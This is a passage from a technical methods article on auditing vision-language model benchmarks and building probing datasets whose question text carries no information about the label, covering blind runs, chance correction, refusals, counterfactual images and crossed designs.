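| InternVL3 | 0.883 | 0.996 | 1.700 | 1.504 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 1.377 | 1.356 | 1.358 | 1.357 |
| Pixtral | 1.138 | 0.925 | 1.105 | 1.444 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.984 | 1.085 | 1.022 | 1.178 |

LLaVA 1.5's error hardly changed with the choice of input, whereas InternVL3's nearly doubled with noise. Pixtral did better with a white field than with no image, and Gemma 3 did worse. With noise, InternVL3's error fell slightly on abstract words, from 0.600 to 0.507, and more than doubled on concrete ones, from 1.066 to 2.262. Lower ratings for every word would produce this pattern, so the noise was probably not a neutral input for InternVL3.

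The methods also give different results on visual benchmarks, not just on word ratings. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems before training it further. It solved 17.5% of them with the diagram, 9.0% with a grey canvas and 6.8% with no image, so it kept 51% of its accuracy with the grey canvas and 39% with no image.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* compares scores with no image and with an extremely blurred one on 42,078 examples from twelve benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 37.8% with no image and 34.1% with the blurred one, but the 3-billion-parameter version scored higher with the blurred image (37.2%) than with none (34.8%). The blur scores came from an earlier run, which may account for part of the difference. A blind score is hard to interpret unless researchers report how they removed the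 image, and a conclusion that holds under only one method is weak.

### Removing the question as well

Text-only accuracy depends on information in both the question and the answer options. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) separated the two by testing 14 models with four prompts on multiple-choice questions from ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench.

| Prompt | Image | Question | Options | What the accuracy reflects |
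|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text | yes | yes | yes | ordinary performance |
| Image only | yes | no | yes | how far the picture points to one option when the model doesn't know what the question is |
| Text only | no | yes | yes | general knowledge, the question's wording and the options |
| Options only | no | no | yes | one option looking more plausible, or a favoured position in the list |

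The differences between the scores are more informative than the scores. If a model gets 40% with text only and 38% with the options alone, the question adds almost nothing, and rewriting the wrong options would help more than rewriting the question. If the score with image and text is well above both the image-only and the text-only score, most of the questions require both. One such SEED-Bench question asks for the colour of the chair next to the blue couch. Answering it requires the question to identify the object and the image to determine its colour.

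The text-only prompt states that no image is available, so it does not measure how a model answers when the image is removed without notice. It also instructs the model to output only an option letter, and Zhang and colleagues counted any response without a valid letter as wrong.

The four prompts are better for describing a whole benchmark than for classifying a single question. Zhang and colleagues had people answer 1,000 questions from each benchmark, some seeing only the image and options and others only the question and options. They then labelled each question by which inputs were enough to answer it. Classifying questions directly from the models' accuracy differences matched 41.5% of these labels on average, compared with 25% for random labelling. A statistical model that also used an estimate of where each question's information lies matched 61.3%.

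Some of the disagreement comes from the human labels. The text counted as enough if at least three of five people answered correctly from it. Five people guessing at random would meet that standard on about 10% of questions with four options and 50% of questions with two.

Benchmark builders can use the same comparisons while they write questions. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026, *Jako Tako or Fluent?*) gave 11 models the images and answer options from PoVisLE, a Polish benchmark, but withheld the questions. When the models succeeded more than about 60% of the time, the team reviewed the question and, for example, replaced the wrong options or asked for a free-text answer. They also ran the questions without images and reworded or removed those that models could still answer.

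### Correcting for chance

The mirage score is the raw ratio of accuracy without images to accuracy with them, so lucky guesses raise it. Ye and colleagues subtract chance from both accuracies to get *chance-corrected blind retention*:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

Here $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the two accuracies, and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. For multiple-choice questions, $c$ is the average of $1/k$ over the questions, where $k$ is the number of options. For free-text answers, it is zero. A value of 0 means the model without the image does no better than guessing, and 1 means it loses no accuracy when the image is removed. The formula only makes sense if $a_{\text{image}}$ is above $c$.

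Qwen2.5-VL-3B had nearly the same raw ratio on BLINK (0.83) and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse (0.85), but after correction its retention was 0.27 on BLINK and 0.66 on MathVerse. Guessing alone would reach about 77% of the model's accuracy with images on BLINK, so most of what it appeared to keep there was luck. On MathVerse, guessing would reach only about 56%. Both percentages can be derived from the published ratios by dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $a_{\text{image}}$.

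Each MicroVQA question has five options, and correcting for chance lowers GPT-5.1's figure from 71% to 57%. The model therefore kept more than half of its above-chance accuracy without the image.

Corrected retention is unstable when a model scores barely above chance with the image. On questions with four options, a model that scores 30% with images and 27% without has a retention of 40%. One more percentage point in the blind run would raise it to 60%. If one answer is more common than the others, setting $c$ to the accuracy of always giving that answer is safer than setting it to the accuracy of random guessing.

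A researcher can make lucky guesses rare instead of subtracting them from the score. Kołos and colleagues present each multiple-choice question once for every rotation of its options and give credit only if the model is right every time. With four options, a model that guesses at random each time would get credit for an average of one question in 256, and a model that always picks the first option would never get credit. A model that prefers "grey" for pavements would still pass, because its preference depends on what the option says, not where it appears. Rotation therefore keeps the effect of the language prior, which is what a blind run should measure.

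### Comparing the two runs question by question

Overall accuracy doesn't show which questions the image helps with. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) ran InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano on the 1,500 four-option questions in MMStar, with and without the images. MMStar's builders had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve. On each of 303 questions (20.2%), the three models' average accuracy was still the same in both runs.

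A model can get the same result on a question with and without the image by chance, so ties don't show that a fifth of MMStar needs no image. For example, a model might answer 60% of questions correctly with images and 30% without. If its successes in the two runs are unrelated, it will be right in both on 18% of the questions and wrong in both on 28%, so the runs will tie on 46%.

To estimate the number of accidental ties, Degtiarev and colleagues used a *permutation null*. They randomly reassigned the blind run's results to questions, using the same reassignment for all three models. This preserves each model's blind accuracy and the models' tendency to succeed together, but breaks the link between a question's two results. They did this 999 times, counting the ties each time. On average, 17.0% of the questions were ties in the permuted data. The observed share was 3.2 percentage points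 higher, or about 48 questions, and no permutation produced as many ties as the real data.

The excess shows that results with and without the image are related, but it doesn't show that the text contains the right answer. On 164 of the 303 questions, every model was wrong in both runs. An incorrect label could cause this, and so could a wrong option that the models tend to pick with or without the image. All three models were right without the image on only 26 questions.

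The excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6), and there was none in coarse perception (−1.7). This fits the idea that models use knowledge in place of the image, since prior knowledge helps more with science questions than with identifying what is in a photograph. Incorrect labels are also unlikely to be the main cause. The questions most likely to be mislabeled are those on which the models agreed on the same answer and it was marked wrong, and these were most common in the perception categories. Degtiarev and colleagues say that confirming the mechanism would require reviewing the individual questions.

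### Treating refusals

Refusals distorted the MMStar results considerably. Without images, 67.5% of gpt-5-nano's responses contained no option that the letter-matching software could read, compared with 20.5% for InternVL3-8B and 1.1% for Ristretto-3B. Some unreadable responses were answers in free-form prose rather than refusals, which is why 10.3% of gpt-5-nano's responses were unreadable even with images. A language model judge could interpret these answers, and using it instead of the software changed the share of ties by only 0.4 points.

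A refusal earns no credit, so it makes the image look necessary if the model was right with the image and creates a tie if it was wrong. Because gpt-5-nano declined so often, the count of 26 questions that all three models answered correctly without the image is probably too low as a measure of how many can be answered from text. The results for pairs of models show how much this count depends on gpt-5-nano.

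| Models | Questions with no gain | Permutation null | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 20.2% | 17.0% | 3.2 |
| Without InternVL3-8B | 27.9% | 24.1% | 3.7 |
| Without Ristretto-3B | 25.5% | 21.9% | 3.6 |
| Without gpt-5-nano | 34.4% | 26.7% | 7.7 |

All three pairs have more ties than the full set because the average of two models can take fewer values. It is therefore fairer to compare the pairs with each other, and the pair without gpt-5-nano has about twice the excess of either of the others. Gpt-5-nano's refusals are probably a large part of the reason, although it also differs from the other models in other ways.

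Chance correction makes refusals harder to score, since it assumes that a model guesses when it doesn't know. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right with images. Without them, it refuses 60 questions, answers 40 and gets 16 of those right. The share of its score that it keeps without images depends almost entirely on how the researcher scores the refusals.

| Treatment of refusals | Blind accuracy | Corrected retention |
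|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 16% | −26% |
| Credit them at the rate of guessing | 31% | 17% |
| Leave them out | 40% | 43% |

Counting refusals as wrong puts the model below chance, although it scored well above chance on the questions it answered. Leaving refusals out inflates the score if the model answered only the easier questions. If they are left out, the accuracy with images should be measured on the same 40 questions, but the table uses 60% throughout. Scoring refusals at chance assumes that the model would have done no better than guessing on those questions. No single treatment is correct, so a blind score should be reported with the percentages of right, wrong and refused answers.

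With an open model, a researcher can also take the option letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. This gives an answer to every question, including those the model would have declined to answer, so it measures how the model ranks the options more than how it would respond.

### Why yes/no questions are harder to audit

Degtiarev and colleagues ran the same audit on HallusionBench, which has 951 yes/no questions about charts, illusions and other images. Its builders marked each question as visual-dependent if it cannot be answered without the image, or visual-supplement if the image adds to what one could answer without it. A working audit should find larger gains from the image on the visual-dependent questions, but ranking the questions by gain separated the two kinds no better than chance (AUROC 0.49).

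Luck is one likely reason that some yes/no questions appear not to need their images. Suppose three models all answer a question correctly with the image and guess independently without it. If all three guesses are right, the question will appear not to need its image. This happens one time in eight on a yes/no question and one time in 64 on a question with four options. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when there are only two possible answers. The parts of the audit that read option letters failed completely on yes/no questions, because "yes" and "no" are not option letters.

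Averages over many questions still contained some signal. Ties exceeded the permutation null by 7.6 points for visual-supplement questions and 3.4 points for visual-dependent ones, a difference in the expected direction. With three models and two possible answers, the method can therefore compare large groups of yes/no questions, but it can't identify which individual questions need the image. This matters for cleaning probing datasets by deleting items, because many of these datasets consist of yes/no questions.

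### Blurring the image in steps

A single blind run can reproduce the original answer by luck. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* reduces this risk by blurring each image in seven steps, up to a level at which the outlines of objects can no longer be recognised. If $A_1$ is the answer to the clear image and $A_2, \ldots, A_8$ are the answers at increasing levels of blur, the *consecutive-agreement rule* counts an answer as unchanged through level $i$ only if

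$$A_1 = A_2 = \cdots = A_i.$$

An answer that changes and later returns no longer counts. If a model guessed independently each time on a yes/no question, it would match its original answer at all seven blurred levels with probability $(1/2)^7$, or less than 1%. A model's answers to similar images are far from independent, so an answer can persist for uninteresting reasons more often than this figure suggests.

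The researchers tested three models on twelve benchmarks. On average, 49.2% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers at the strongest blur matched its original answers, but only 32.2% stayed the same at every blur level. The figures were 45.2% and 28.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 57.6% and 48.1% for LLaVA-v1.6-7B.

On RePOPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture, accuracy fell from 92.7% on clear images to 56.8% at the strongest blur. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. The researchers take this as evidence that models can score points on benchmarks with answers that don't depend on the lost detail.

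A model that uses the image properly could produce the same numbers if it read clear pictures with about 93% accuracy and said "no" whenever it couldn't make out the object. As the blur increased, all its "yes" answers would turn into "no" and its "no" answers would stay the same. About half of its answers would never change, and these would remain about 93% correct, as they were on the clear images. Overall accuracy would fall to the share of questions whose correct answer is "no". Only "yes" answers that persist under blur would count against this explanation, and the study's four measures do not separate them from persistent "no" answers.

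The researchers themselves raise a more general objection, that an unchanged answer may be justified if enough evidence survives the blur. Broad areas of colour may be enough to tell whether a photograph shows a beach or a forest. The same blur also removes less evidence from a large image than from a small one. Covering parts of the image has a similar problem. When the researchers masked 25%, 50% and then 75% of each picture, between 48.1% and 65.0% of the answers stayed the same throughout, depending on the model, but the uncovered parts may have contained what the question asked about.

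Stable answers under blur are not evidence of good vision. Of the three models, LLaVA-v1.6-7B kept the most answers under blur and lost the least accuracy, but it also had less visual performance to lose. Its accuracy on clear images was 54.7%, compared with 65.0% and 68.1% for the Qwen models.

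## Building sets in which the question does not predict the label

A researcher planning a probing study can choose images and questions so that the text carries no information about the label. Blind runs measure how far a model's answers depend on the text, but deleting the questions that a blind model gets right does not fix a dataset.

### The independence requirement

Let $Y$ be the label and $Q$ the text that accompanies the image. A set meets the requirement if the share of positive labels is the same for every text $q$ in it:

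$$P(Y = 1 \mid Q = q) = P(Y = 1)$$

$Q$ is all the text the model receives, including the noun, the template, and any answer options and their order. When $Q$ does not predict the label $Y$, $I(Y; Q) = 0$, and a classifier that sees only the question can do no better than guess the more common label. A probe that does better on properly separated test examples must have information from the image.

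The yellow-object data are balanced overall, but the question still predicts the label because "yes" is much more common for bananas than for mugs. Suppose a researcher rebalances the data so that each of the ten objects is yellow in 50 images and another color in 50. The noun lookup gives the same answer for every image of an object, so it is now right on half of them, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. A probe that still scores 80% must be using the images.

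Rebalancing requires either discarding images or finding new ones. The original data contain only 20 bananas that are not yellow and 20 yellow mugs, so discarding images until the labels are balanced leaves 40 per object, or 400 in all. Keeping 1,000 images would require finding 30 more atypical ones for every object. Rebalancing does not change the model's language prior, which may still favor yellow for bananas. But the prior is the same for all 100 banana questions, so it cannot help a probe tell yellow bananas from green ones.

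Labels need to be balanced within each combination of noun and template, not just for each noun and each template separately. Suppose "Is the X yellow?" is asked only about yellow bananas and mugs of other colours, while "Would you call the X yellow?" is asked only about green bananas and yellow mugs. If these four groups are the same size, each noun and each template has as many "yes" labels as "no" labels, but the noun and template together determine every label. This could happen if different people wrote the questions for different batches of images.

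Four designs can meet the requirement. They differ in the shortcuts that remain.

| Design | What a probe could still exploit |
|---|---|
| One question for all images | any visual feature that goes with the label, including the kind of object |
| Equal label shares within each question | visual features that go with the label across questions |
| Counterfactual images | traces of the edit, or a regular pattern in the edits |
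| Two questions crossed with two images | nothing in the question alone or the image alone |

### One question for every image

The simplest design is to ask the same question about every image, because text that never changes cannot predict the label. In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) paired photographs of dogs with the question "Does this image show an animal? The answer must be always yes or no." They then trained a linear probe on the last token's hidden state to predict the breed. They explain that the probe could have memorised the wording if each breed had a different question. They also discarded photographs for which the model did not confidently answer "yes", so its answer could not reveal the breed either.

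When testing the probes, Yu and Lee changed the wording for all the photographs at once, for example from "show" to "feature". The change gives no clue to the breed, but it can shift the hidden states away from those the probe was trained on. At layer 13 of LLaVA-1.5, this one-word change lowered accuracy by about 40%, but accuracy recovered in deeper layers. A probe trained on one wording can therefore fail on another even when the model still encodes the breed.

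The design also limits what a study can show. Yu and Lee ask about animals in general and use the breed as the label, so their probes measure how much visual detail reaches the last token. They do not test whether the model picks out the information needed to answer a particular question.

The objects still need to be balanced when the question is fixed. If a researcher asks "Is the object yellow?" about all 1,000 of the original images, the question no longer names the object, but a probe could still recognise a banana by its shape, even in a black-and-white picture, and score 80% from the object's usual colour. With 50 yellow images of each object, recognising the object does not help the probe predict the answer.

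### Equal shares within each question

A study with several questions can use the same proportion of "yes" and "no" images for every question, as VQA-v2 does with its complementary images. This requires questions that make sense for many images. If each question is written for a single image, the researcher has to balance features of the wording between "yes" and "no" items instead.

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) builds such a set from true or false statements about rendered scenes, such as whether a pink cube would fit between a purple cylinder and an orange sphere. For each of five spatial relations, half of the statements are true. Half of the statements are negated, and each template has three paraphrases. Nine models that received only the text scored between 46% and 52% on 600 statements, about the range that random guessing would produce. None of these models had been trained on the labels,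 so a text classifier trained on them would be a stricter test.

Dan also balanced the statements against a shortcut in the image. For each relation, a simple rule based on the flat image, such as comparing widths in pixels, is right on exactly half of the statements. In randomly arranged scenes, such rules agreed with the truth on 82% to 99% of candidate statements for four of the five relations, so a probe trained on those scenes could have scored well from pixel widths alone.

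This kind of balancing can create new confounds. Scenes in which the pixel rule fails rarely arise by chance, so Dan's software had to construct them, for instance by placing a third object in front of the point where two objects touch. As a result, every "touching" item with a misleading cue involves occlusion. If models do badly on these items, the data cannot separate the effect of the cue from the effect of the occlusion.

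### Counterfactual images

Rebalancing requires atypical images, which are rare for some objects, so researchers make them. They usually make *counterfactual image pairs*, in which both images have the same question but one has been edited to change the correct answer.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, built a set called Visual CounterFact in four steps.

1. They chose objects with a well-known colour or size, such as red strawberries, from lists that people had annotated and from GPT-4o's estimates for the categories of two image datasets.
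2. For each object they retrieved pictures on a white background and kept the one that GPT-4o rated best for colour, identity and realism.
3. They asked the model LLaVA-Next which colours the object was likely to have, then drew a new colour from the five least likely common ones, excluding close matches such as orange for red. For size, they chose pairs of objects that differ at least tenfold and reversed their order.
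4. A segmentation model outlined the object. They changed the hue inside the outline while keeping the texture and shading, or resized the objects and lined them up on a dashed line.

The set contains 575 colour pairs and 877 size pairs, or 2,904 images. The edited colours are about as easy to recognise as the originals. LLaVA-Next correctly named the object's colour in 81.7% of the edited images and 82.1% of the originals.

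The question predicts the label in this set if the label is the object's colour. A text classifier that answers "red" for every strawberry is right on half of the strawberry images, which is well above chance when there are many colours. The question doesn't predict the label if the label is whether the object has its usual colour, because each noun then has one positive and one negative image.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, made 1,392 test images for VLMBias, which covers animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. For the animals, they asked o4-mini for 100 well-known species and had Gemini-2.0 Flash draw each from the side and then add one leg. They checked the results by hand and kept 91 animals (23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five). They scaled each picture to three sizes, giving 273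 images.

The questions in VLMBias are neutral, for example "How many legs does this animal have?" Several earlier benchmarks put a misleading claim in the question, so it was unclear whether the text or the image caused the errors. Vo and colleagues also used 66 unmodified images to check that their five models could recognize the subjects and count the relevant parts. All five models were right on every unmodified image, but they averaged 17.05% on the counterfactual images.

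Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, paired each question with three images instead of two. Their set, ViLP, has 300 questions and 900 combinations of question, image and answer. One image fits the answer that the question suggests, $a_{\text{prior}}$, and two call for a different answer, $a_{\text{test}}$. A soccer ball in the shape of a torus is one example. The two unusual images have to satisfy these conditions, where each $\delta$ is a threshold:

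$$P(a_{\text{prior}} \mid Q) \geq \delta_1, \qquad P(a_{\text{test}} \mid Q, I) \geq \delta_2$$

$$P(a_{\text{test}} \mid Q) \leq \delta_4, \qquad P(a_{\text{prior}} \mid Q, I) \leq \delta_4$$

In words, the text alone must strongly suggest the usual answer and make the other one unlikely, and the image $I$ must reverse this. The two answers must also differ substantially. Luo and colleagues used human expectations to judge these probabilities, and they strengthened the prior by opening each question with a fact that points to the usual answer. People scored about 98% and GPT-4o scored 66.17%.

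ViLP also shows that the label can be independent of the question without equal numbers of positive and negative labels. Suppose a probe has to predict whether an image fits the usual answer to the question. Each question has one image that fits and two that do not, so always guessing "does not fit" is right 67% of the time. But the positive label is equally likely for every question, so a classifier that sees only the question has an AUROC of 0.5.

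Some counterfactual sets reverse the language prior instead of removing it. In the language-prior test of *VLind-Bench* (2024), each image contradicts common knowledge and comes with two statements. One picture shows the Statue of Liberty with a sword, so the statement that she holds a sword is true and the statement that she holds a torch is false. The common-sense statement is always false, so a text classifier that recognises common sense could label every statement correctly. This doesn't undermine a test of whether models rely on their priors, but a probing set would also need ordinary images in which the torch statement is true.

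### What an edit can give away

When a set pairs original images with edited ones, a probe may detect the edit instead of the property. If the label is "has its usual colour", every positive image is an original and every negative image is edited. A recoloured strawberry may have an unnatural edge or a hue that photographs seldom contain. In VLMBias, the correct answer to "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" is "no" for all the five-legged mammals and "yes" for their originals, so a probe could answer correctly by recognising traces of Gemini's editing.

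Passing both images through the same process weakens this shortcut. For example, a researcher could also change the hue of the typical strawberry, from one natural red to another. Generating every image from scratch also helps, but only partly. Luo and colleagues sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to get one unusual image right, and images selected this heavily may differ from those a generator produces easily.

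An edit that always follows the same rule can also reveal the label. Every counterfactual animal in VLMBias has its usual number of legs plus one. The question does not name the animal, so the text does not predict the label, but a probe trained only on the counterfactual images just has to tell birds from mammals to answer "three" or "five" correctly. If the question did name the animal, a text classifier could reach 100%. Vo and colleagues avoided this for the flags and game boards by adding an element to some images and removing one from others, so knowing the flag still leaves two possible counts. Varying the number of legs added or removed and including the original images would fix the problem for the animals.

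A counterfactual image must also have a clear correct answer. *CounterCount* (2026), a set of counterfactual counting images, lists ambiguous pictures among the weaknesses of an earlier benchmark, CDH-Bench. Vo and colleagues had people reject debatable images. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) classifies the models' outputs as visually correct, consistent with the prior, or ambiguous. Ambiguity is especially harmful in a probing set if it is more common among the edited images, because the probe's errors then concentrate on one label.

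### Crossing two questions with two images

Asking a second question about the same pair of images removes the advantage a model gains from detecting the edit. For example, one could ask the same two questions about an image of a red strawberry and a copy recoloured blue.

| | "Is the strawberry red?" | "Is the strawberry blue?" |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | yes | no |
| Recoloured image | no | yes |

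Each question is paired with two images, and its answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. Each image likewise has one "yes" question and one "no" question. A classifier given only the question or only the image therefore does no better than chance. Adding a score for the image to a score for the question cannot fully separate the labels either. The scores of the two "yes" pairs have the same sum as those of the two "no" pairs, so the "yes" pairs cannot both score higher than both "no" pairs. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined the question with the image in its hidden state.

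Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, applied this design to video. They tested whether a model's hidden states indicate that the frames shown so far contain the evidence needed for the current question, a property they call *evidence readiness*. The labels came from annotators' timestamps for the videos, so they did not depend on the model's answers. The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state of the last prompt token, taken from Qwen3-VL-8B in most experiments.

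Ben-Ami and colleagues built each group of four examples, a *crossed quad*, as follows.

1. Choose two questions about one video, $q_1$ and $q_2$, whose evidence intervals do not overlap. An interval runs from the start of the earliest piece of evidence to the end of the latest.
2. Cut a window $W_1$ that contains all the evidence for $q_1$ and none for $q_2$, and a window $W_2$ that does the reverse. Leave a margin of half a second between the evidence and the edge of the window.
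3. Pair both windows with both questions. $W_1$ is "ready" for $q_1$ and "not ready" for $q_2$, and $W_2$ is the opposite.
4. Discard the group if only one of the two windows can be made. The question whose evidence fits into a window tends to be the one with the shorter interval, so incomplete groups would make the label depend on the question and on the window's position.

The design guarantees an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for any statistic $f(W)$ computed from the window alone, such as its brightness, the amount of motion or the time elapsed. In each quad, the "ready" examples have the values $f(W_1)$ and $f(W_2)$, and so do the "not ready" examples. Since the two classes have identical lists of values, a random "ready" example is as likely to rank above a random "not ready" one as below it. The same argument applies to any statistic computed from the question alone.

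On 1,208 quads from NExT-GQA, a set of questions about everyday videos, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.727 (95% interval 0.710 to 0.745). Ben-Ami and colleagues also compared the probe's scores for the two questions on identical frames. The question whose evidence was in the window got the higher score in 66.1% of 2,404 comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance, so the signal is real but far from reliable.

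The result held on a second set of 311 quads, where the figure was 70.7%, although the two sets share many videos. Another model, InternVL3.5-8B, reached 65.4% on the first set. The two models agreed only weakly on which comparisons were easy, with correlations of about 0.2 between their score differences.

In a more controlled version, Ben-Ami and colleagues pasted coloured objects into cooking videos and asked for the colour of either the object in view or one that never appeared. They balanced usual and unusual colours so that a pasted object did not imply an unusual colour. The signal was much clearer, with a change of question reversing the probe's score in the expected direction on 98.1% of 520 pairs.

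The quads also show how often a model can answer correctly without the relevant evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 77.9% of questions when the window contained their evidence and on 63.9% when it contained none. Guessing among the five options would be right 20% of the time. Some of the correct answers given without the evidence could come from the rest of the scene and some from the text. A probe trained on whether the model was right would not separate these from answers based on the evidence, so labels from timestamps are better here.

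### The difference-in-differences

A single change of question is weaker evidence than the whole quad. The probe may give one question a higher score than another whatever the video shows, perhaps because of its length or phrasing. To cancel such effects, Ben-Ami and colleagues computed a *difference-in-differences* (DiD) for each quad. Let $s(W, q)$ be the probe's estimated probability that window $W$ is ready for question $q$, and let $\Delta(W)$ be the amount by which the score for $q_1$ exceeds the score for $q_2$ on the same window:

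$$\Delta(W) = s(W, q_1) - s(W, q_2), \qquad \text{DiD} = \Delta(W_1) - \Delta(W_2)$$

A preference for one question adds the same amount to $\Delta(W_1)$ and $\Delta(W_2)$, so the subtraction removes it. A preference for one window cancels within $\Delta(W)$, because both scores come from that window. Two invented quads show how this works.

| Quad | Window | Score for $q_1$ | Score for $q_2$ | $\Delta(W)$ |
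|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe follows the wording | $W_1$ | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Probe follows the wording | $W_2$ | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Probe follows the evidence | $W_1$ | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Probe follows the evidence | $W_2$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The DiD is 0 for the first quad and 0.6 for the second. On $W_1$ alone, both probes appear to respond correctly to the question, but only the second also reverses its ranking on $W_2$. In the NExT-GQA data, the average DiD was 0.429, with an interval from 0.378 to 0.482, and it was positive in 945 of the 1,196 complete quads. The size of the DiD depends on how the probe scales its probabilities, so Ben-Ami and colleagues base their claim on its sign and its distance from zero.

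The crossed design does not show which match between question and video the probe detects. If a question is about a ball, the window with the evidence is more likely to show a ball. A probe that detects whether the object named in the question is visible would therefore have a positive DiD even if the frames were not enough to answer the question. Distinguishing detection of the object from detection of the evidence requires negative examples in which the object is visible but the relevant event does not happen. Another of Ben-Ami and colleagues' sets, built from kitchen videos, has 508 such examples among its 2,400 negative windows.

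### Where the negative examples come from

Many sets cannot be crossed completely, and then the choice of negative examples matters a great deal. Ben-Ami and colleagues showed this with Oops!, a collection of clips in which something goes wrong at a known moment. They first took all the "not ready" windows from before that moment. A classifier given only each window's end time reached an AUROC of 0.950, because late windows were labeled "ready" and early ones "not ready".

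They then took "not ready" windows from both before and after the event, and the time-only classifier fell to 0.527. The probe fell much less, from 0.919 to 0.874, so it did not rely mainly on time. If they had used only the first set, the time-only classifier would have beaten the probe. Small random shifts of the boundary did not solve the problem, because they left only 26 to 69 usable items and time still predicted the label with an AUROC of at least 0.92.

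Still images have similar shortcuts. If the yellow bananas all come from a shop's catalogue and the green ones from holiday photographs, the background predicts the label. Ben-Ami and colleagues' software checks for such shortcuts before it writes a dataset. It computes the AUROC of each visible nuisance property against the label and stops if any is too far from 0.5 in either direction. A property with an AUROC of 0.428 is as informative as one with 0.572, because a probe can reverse the prediction. Their usual remedy is to keep the property constant within each item, which is more reliable than varying it at random.

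### Answer options

In multiple-choice sets, the options can reveal the answer even if the question never changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) chose the wrong options in *MMPB* to prevent this. The benchmark gives a model information about a person, such as a list of likes, and asks about a picture. At least one wrong option fits only the person, and others fit only the picture. They also shuffled the options and used both affirmative and negative wordings for yes/no questions.

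Wrong options that resemble the correct one can reveal which one is correct. Ben-Ami and colleagues' questions about kitchen videos give five options for the action the person performs. One wrong option shares the correct action's verb, another shares its object, and the remaining two share neither. For example, the correct option "cut onion" might appear with "cut carrot" and "wash onion". The correct option is therefore usually the only one that overlaps with two others.

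Qwen3-VL-8B chose the "correct" action in 847 of the 2,400 windows where that action did not occur (35%, compared with 20% for guessing). The scene could also explain this, since an onion on a chopping board suggests cutting. The readiness probe is unaffected either way, because each question and its options appear once with each label.

Ben-Ami and colleagues did test the options in another of their sets, which asks "Which event happens in this clip?" and offers five captions, matched for length and with the position of the correct one balanced. A text-only model scored 15.5% and 14.7% on two versions, against 20% for guessing, and they conclude that the options do not reveal the answer. But if the test covered all 600 items in each version, these scores are roughly three standard errors below chance. Unless the model left some items unanswered, it may have tended to avoid the correct caption,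 and a trained classifier could exploit that pattern.

### Splitting the data

Even a balanced set can give misleading results if the researcher divides it badly. Suppose a random 80 of the 100 rebalanced bananas, 50 yellow and 50 not, go into the training set. If 42 of those 80 are yellow, only 8 of the 20 test bananas are. A noun lookup learns to answer "yes" from the training set and is right on 8 of the 20. For the same reason, its accuracy averages about 42% over random splits, not 50%. If the researcher tests one banana at a time and trains on the other 99, the lookup is wrong every time.

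Counterfactual pairs are more vulnerable because each question has only two images. If the "yes" image is in the training set and the "no" image is in the test set, a text classifier that memorises the questions gets the test item wrong. Ben-Ami and colleagues observed the same effect with images. In their set of pasted objects, two questions with opposite labels share the same frames. They first split the questions into training and test sets by object, which separated the pairs, and a probe on the raw visual features had an AUROC of 0.069. When they kept the pairs together, the AUROC was exactly 0.500.

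A text baseline that scores below chance is a warning that the set may not be clean. It also makes comparisons unfair, because a split that pushes the baseline below 0.5 makes the probe appear to beat it by a wide margin. The same split can lower the probe's own score, since a probe that relies partly on the question will apply a pattern learned in training that is reversed in the test set.

The following rules prevent most of these problems.

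- Keep both images of a counterfactual pair, or all four examples of a crossed quad, on the same side of the split.
- Keep copies together. The three sizes of each VLMBias animal are the same picture, so a random split would put versions of one image in both the training and the test set.
- Balance the labels within each question in the training set and in the test set, as well as overall.
- Hold out whole groups of the kind that the conclusion is about. To claim that a probe reads yellowness in general, train it on some objects and test it on others.
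- Choose settings and scale the features using the training data only.

Holding out whole groups matters because a probe can learn a separate rule for each object. If bananas and mugs appear in both the training and test sets, it may learn what yellow bananas and yellow mugs look like without learning what they have in common. A probe can also learn a separate rule for each template, as Yu and Lee showed by changing a single word. When Ben-Ami and colleagues tested a probe on types of video it had not trained on, its AUROC was between 0.653 and 0.761, compared with 0.745 to 0.874 for probes trained and tested on the same type.

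The rules can conflict. If a crossed set pairs a question about the banana with one about the mug, holding out bananas but not mugs would split the quads. The researcher can avoid this by always pairing the same objects, so that bananas appear only with mugs and lemons only with chairs, and holding out both members of a pair.

### A check before any probing

A text classifier can reveal most failures of independence before the researcher extracts a single hidden state.

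1. Save the exact text that the model will receive for each example, including the options in their final order.
2. Train a classifier to predict the probe's labels from this text, using the splits planned for the probe. Logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs is a reasonable start. A second classifier on sentence embeddings can catch regularities of meaning that word counts miss.
3. Compute the AUROC on the test examples.
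4. Resample whole pairs, quads or videos with replacement, recompute the AUROC each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Resampling individual examples would make the interval too narrow, because examples in the same group are related.
5. Compare the whole interval with limits set in advance, such as 0.45 and 0.55.

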